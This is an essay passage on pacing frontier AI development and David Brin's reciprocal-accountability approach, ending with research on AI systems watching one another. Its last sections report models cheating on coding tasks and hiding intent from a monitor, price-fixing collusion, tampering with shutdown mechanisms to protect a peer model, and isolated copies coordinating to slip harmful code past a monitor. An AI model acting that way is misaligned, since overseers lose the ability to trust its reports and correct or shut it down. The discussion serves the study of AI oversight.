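The main proposals of 2026 are conditional. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

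Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei (November 2026) opposes a general pause but proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

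The wait is meant to slow the loop that Good and Vinge described. If every generation of models had to wait 60 to 90 days, a year could produce no more than about four to six generations, however quickly the machines worked. That would give people time to examine one model before it shaped another, though it would not make any of them safe.

"AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all backed the September call, which looks like either the consensus Brin thought impossible or an agreement among the leading firms. But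 a waiting period would set the leaders back the most, because they have the strongest models to hold back. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers until their models reached a dangerous level.

A government that can block AI training could abuse that power by favoring friendly companies or keeping the best models for itself. This is a modest version of Brin's worry about hierarchy, and the answer depends on who can watch the regulator.

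AI is harder to develop in secret than the desktop laboratory. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide even in a remote place like the Himalayas. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a rule that is enforceable now may not be in ten years. Counting a company's chips also does not show outsiders whether a model is using them to design its successor, which is a good argument for Amodei's resident evaluators.

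Foreign competition is the most difficult problem. If American companies were six months ahead of their rivals and paused while those rivals kept working, two or three pauses would use up the lead. An international agreement to pause together would avoid this, but each government would need a way to inspect the others' laboratories. Without inspections, a country could cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly developed germ weapons after signing a treaty that banned them.

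## Openness and mutual criticism as the safeguard

If a society cannot reliably ban dangerous technologies, it has to catch its mistakes early and survive the ones it misses. Brin calls these tasks anticipation and resiliency.

Anticipation means using thought experiments to find failures in advance. A biologist does this by asking what a malicious customer could order from a DNA-printing company, and in Brin's view a good novelist does it too. In *sci fi warnings and optimism calling*, Brin (2016) credits science fiction with "self-preventing prophecies", warnings that lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. In remarks published by Gizmodo, he gives George Orwell as an example. A warning is not enough, because people must also believe they can solve the problem and then work on it.

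Resilience means building systems that can cope with failures nobody foresaw, such as a food supply with many producers or a town whose residents can organize themselves when officials are slow. It can also discourage attackers. In 2009 slides hosted by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Brin wants citizens to be so resilient that no single attack would change society enough to seem worth attempting. He calls this the "UA93 Effect", after the hijacked airliner whose passengers fought back on 11 September 2001. They had no plan for such an attack but had learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes. According to a Potomac Institute summary of a 2013 seminar, Brin thought anticipation was already happening and resilience was still needed.

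### How reciprocal accountability works

Both tasks depend on somebody noticing faults and admitting them. People are poor at seeing their own errors and very good at seeing other people's, so Brin wants rival parties to watch, criticize and correct one another. He calls this reciprocal accountability. It has five steps:

1. Information is open, so outsiders can see what a company, laboratory or government is doing.
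2. Rivals have a reason to look for faults, such as money, votes or reputation.
3. Laws and customs protect the critics from retaliation.
4. The critics expose an error to people who can judge whether it is real.
5. Someone with the power to correct the error does so in time.

Brin developed the idea in *The Transparent Society* (1998), which opens with two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In the first, only the police see the pictures. In the second, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin assumes the cameras are coming anyway and asks who will control them.

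The same year, in his comment on Vinge, Brin wrote that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on the mutual accountability that comes from open information. In each, people can benefit from finding others' faults. A scientist can build a career by refuting a famous result, a defense lawyer looks for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, opposition parties publicize a government's failures, and companies take customers from rivals that sell bad products.

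Brin later claimed in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that markets, science and democracy flourish "in direct proportion" to how much their participants know. That is too strong, because these institutions also rely on selective secrecy. Voters cast secret ballots so that employers and officials cannot punish them, and journals often hide reviewers' names so that junior scientists can criticize senior ones. Protecting critics sometimes requires concealing their identities, so the first and third steps can conflict. Brin wants to protect privacy, but he expects people to defend it by catching snoopers. He compares an open society to a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because others can see them doing it.

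### Finding a flaw and fixing it

HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, went through all five steps successfully in 2026. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They published the design for other cryptographers, who build reputations by breaking such schemes. Experts reviewed it for two years and missed a serious weakness. Anthropic then reported in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

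HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). Nobody had deployed it, so no user had to replace anything. The episode is good evidence for Brin's method, though the conditions were unusually favorable. Other experts could check the attack mathematically, and the designers could remove the danger by withdrawing the proposal. The two years of unsuccessful review also show that publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone has the time and skill to find its flaws, a search that AI made much easier.

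Fixing flaws in existing software has gone less well. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found, and the security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of it. "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total were marked fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and some reports may have been very recent.

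The gap between finding flaws and repairing them is large because a model can search many programs at once, while a maintainer, often a volunteer, must confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Until users install the repair, anyone who learns of the flaw can use it against them. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details later. Brin's method has to allow for this temporary secrecy, and it needs people to pay for repairs as well as criticism.

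### Irreversible errors and dangerous knowledge

People must also survive a mistake to correct it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that humanity cannot handle the danger of extinction by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. Resiliency would not help after extinction either. Brin's answer is anticipation, which means imagining mistakes in advance so that people can avoid them. But this works only for disasters that someone has imagined and others have taken seriously. Its success is also hard to measure. For example, nobody can prove that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* prevented a tyranny.

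Openness can also cause the disaster. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, examined the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, in 2005 American researchers published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Kurzweil and Joy, who disagreed about relinquishment, protested together in *The New York Times*. Supporters of publication replied that other scientists needed the sequence to develop vaccines and treatments. Both sides had a point, because the same information can help attackers and defenders. But a published genome stays useful to attackers for longer than a published software flaw, because developing a vaccine takes longer than fixing software.

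Brin doubts that secrecy would work for long. He argues on *David Brin's transparency page* that everything eventually leaks and that nobody has ever shown that controlling information is effective. He also thinks secrecy makes the people inside it careless. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer's warning that undetected error flourishes in secrecy, which carries some weight because Oppenheimer had run the secret laboratory at Los Alamos. But a temporary secret can still be useful. If a dangerous genetic sequence would leak in five years and a vaccine would take four, keeping the sequence secret could save many lives.

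In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery, and among billions of people, a few would do it. Bostrom argues that a civilization in this position would need extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials monitoring suspicious cases.

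Brin's second city also has many cameras, but its citizens can use them to watch the officials. That would reduce the risk that preventive policing becomes a permanent tyranny, but it might not stop the bomb maker. A neighbor watching someone handle test tubes cannot tell a vaccine from a weapon, and everyone who can see the bomb maker's bench can also copy the recipe. In his 2009 slides, Brin recommends universal accountability and a smaller "supply of anger". Both would probably make attacks rarer, but that is not sufficient if one attack is enough to destroy civilization.

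### Schneier's objection about power

The security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that citizens should watch the government, but denies that mutual visibility makes it safe for the government to watch them. His example in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) is a police stop. An officer who sees a citizen's identity card can search databases, create a police record or put the person on a watch list, while the citizen gains no comparable power from seeing the officer's card.

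Schneier compares existing power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. For example, if the value of ten facts is 10 raised to a person's power, the facts are worth 10 to someone with power 1 and 1,000 to someone with power 3. An equal exchange of facts therefore greatly widens the gap in power between them. The equation is only an analogy, and nobody has measured the exponents, but it describes the police stop well.

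Brin replies that secrecy is even worse for the weak because it lets the powerful exploit their advantages unseen. His remedy is to set elites against one another: unions against management, regulators against business magnates, lawyers against large corporations. Ordinary people can also join campaigning organizations, which pool their influence and so raise what Brin calls their common "Schneier exponent". He asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, and suspects the powerful would. He concedes that "elites keep rediscovering tricks of secret collusion".

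Brin and Schneier disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Schneier wants cameras trained on police, recorded interrogations and open government records. He cites Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested at seventeen over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective, Christopher Perino, denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen and charged Perino with perjury.

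The recording proved the detective's lie, but it helped Crespo only because a court had power over the detective and was willing to act. Schneier is therefore right that visibility alone does not equalize power, and Brin is right that a divided government gives the weak somebody to appeal to. In *deep insights on info age problems*, Brin (2013) also complained that the security analyst Dan Geer had dismissed the possibility that both sides could benefit from transparency. Both sides sometimes do benefit, since a recording can protect an honest officer from a false complaint as well as a suspect from a dishonest officer.

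Evidence can also fail to persuade anyone. *The Transparent Society* (1998) asks whether people would still argue about the Kennedy assassination if fifty cameras had been rolling instead of Abraham Zapruder's one. *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), a critical blog post, answers that it would depend on whose cameras they were. It also warns that spam, scandal and manufactured debate can obscure even well-documented facts. Brin advises having lots of witnesses, but this works only if they are independent. One person can now use AI to generate fifty convincing videos, so having many recordings is weaker evidence than it was in 1998.

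### Arms races

In Vinge's 1998 example of two states racing to build a superhuman mind, secrecy prevents scientists and citizens from correcting either program. But watching each other only makes the states more reckless, because neither can safely make the other stop.

Being able to observe each other has sometimes helped rivals slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and their 1972 arms agreements relied on satellites to detect cheating. But the two governments also had to agree on limits. Satellites cannot show what an AI data center is computing, and Brin has no convincing way to get a government to be open when it thinks it is about to win.

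### Rival AI systems as watchdogs

Brin has recommended the same method for AI since at least 2016. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he doubts that companies and governments will build strict enough rules into their machines, and he expects clever machines to reinterpret the rules as lawyers do. He doesn't trust moral instruction either, since thousands of years of preaching never restrained the worst people. If a powerful AI might get out of control, he would give it rivals that are just as smart and have an interest in stopping it. They would have to be independent of one another, relatively equal, and rewarded for holding one another accountable. He admits this would be difficult to set up.

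People would keep some influence because competing machines would want allies. In the Lifeboat Foundation piece, Brin predicts that friendly machines will do better than unethical ones because humans will side with them. That prediction depends on humans still having something to offer. In 1215 England's barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which mainly protected their own interests. Competing AI systems could likewise restrain one another without doing much for people.

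Rewards and punishments also require a stable identity, which software lacks because it can copy itself or run under another name. In "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else", a 2023 article in *Wired*, Brin proposed giving each advanced AI a registered identity anchored in particular hardware. People and other machines could then refuse to deal with any AI without one. His 2026 book *AIlien Minds* again argues for many separate, identifiable systems with incentives to expose one another's misconduct. In January 2026 Brin called such mutual accountability "the only method that ever tamed human predators".

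Experiments show that one AI can catch another misbehaving. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o monitor a stronger model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, but 60 percent when it could see only the actions. The result supports Brin's emphasis on openness and suggests that a monitor need not be as capable as the system it watches. But when the researchers also trained the stronger model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions.

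Independence is hard to achieve because companies train their models on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them, so a dozen such watchdogs might all miss the same fault.

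Models can also cooperate against the people who rely on them to compete. "Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench" (Andon Labs, February 2026) describes a simulation in which AI systems ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, persuaded its competitors to fix prices. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown. Some models inflated the other model's scores or tampered with the shutdown mechanism, although nobody had told them to protect the other model. These situations were artificial, but they are close to the one in which Brin wants AI systems to report one another.

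Keeping the systems apart may not stop them from coordinating. Järviniemi (2025), in *Subversion via Focal Points*, asked two isolated copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find a shared signal that would let one slip harmful code past the other. They usually failed but sometimes succeeded. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" that AI agents meant to be isolated had coordinated in July. The Metro Silicon Valley extract from Brin's book quotes former Google chief Eric Schmidt as expecting millions of agents to start working together.

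Brin's proposed rewards might change this behavior. The United States already uses a similar incentive against human price-fixers: the first company to confess to a cartel can escape criminal prosecution, so every member has reason to fear that another will do so first. An AI that earned more by exposing a cartel than by joining it might also defect. But rewards for accusations encourage false ones, so somebody must be able to check them. Human cryptographers could check the attack on HAWK, but if one superhuman system accused another of a plot too complicated for people to follow, people would have to ask a third system to judge, and it might be part of the plot.
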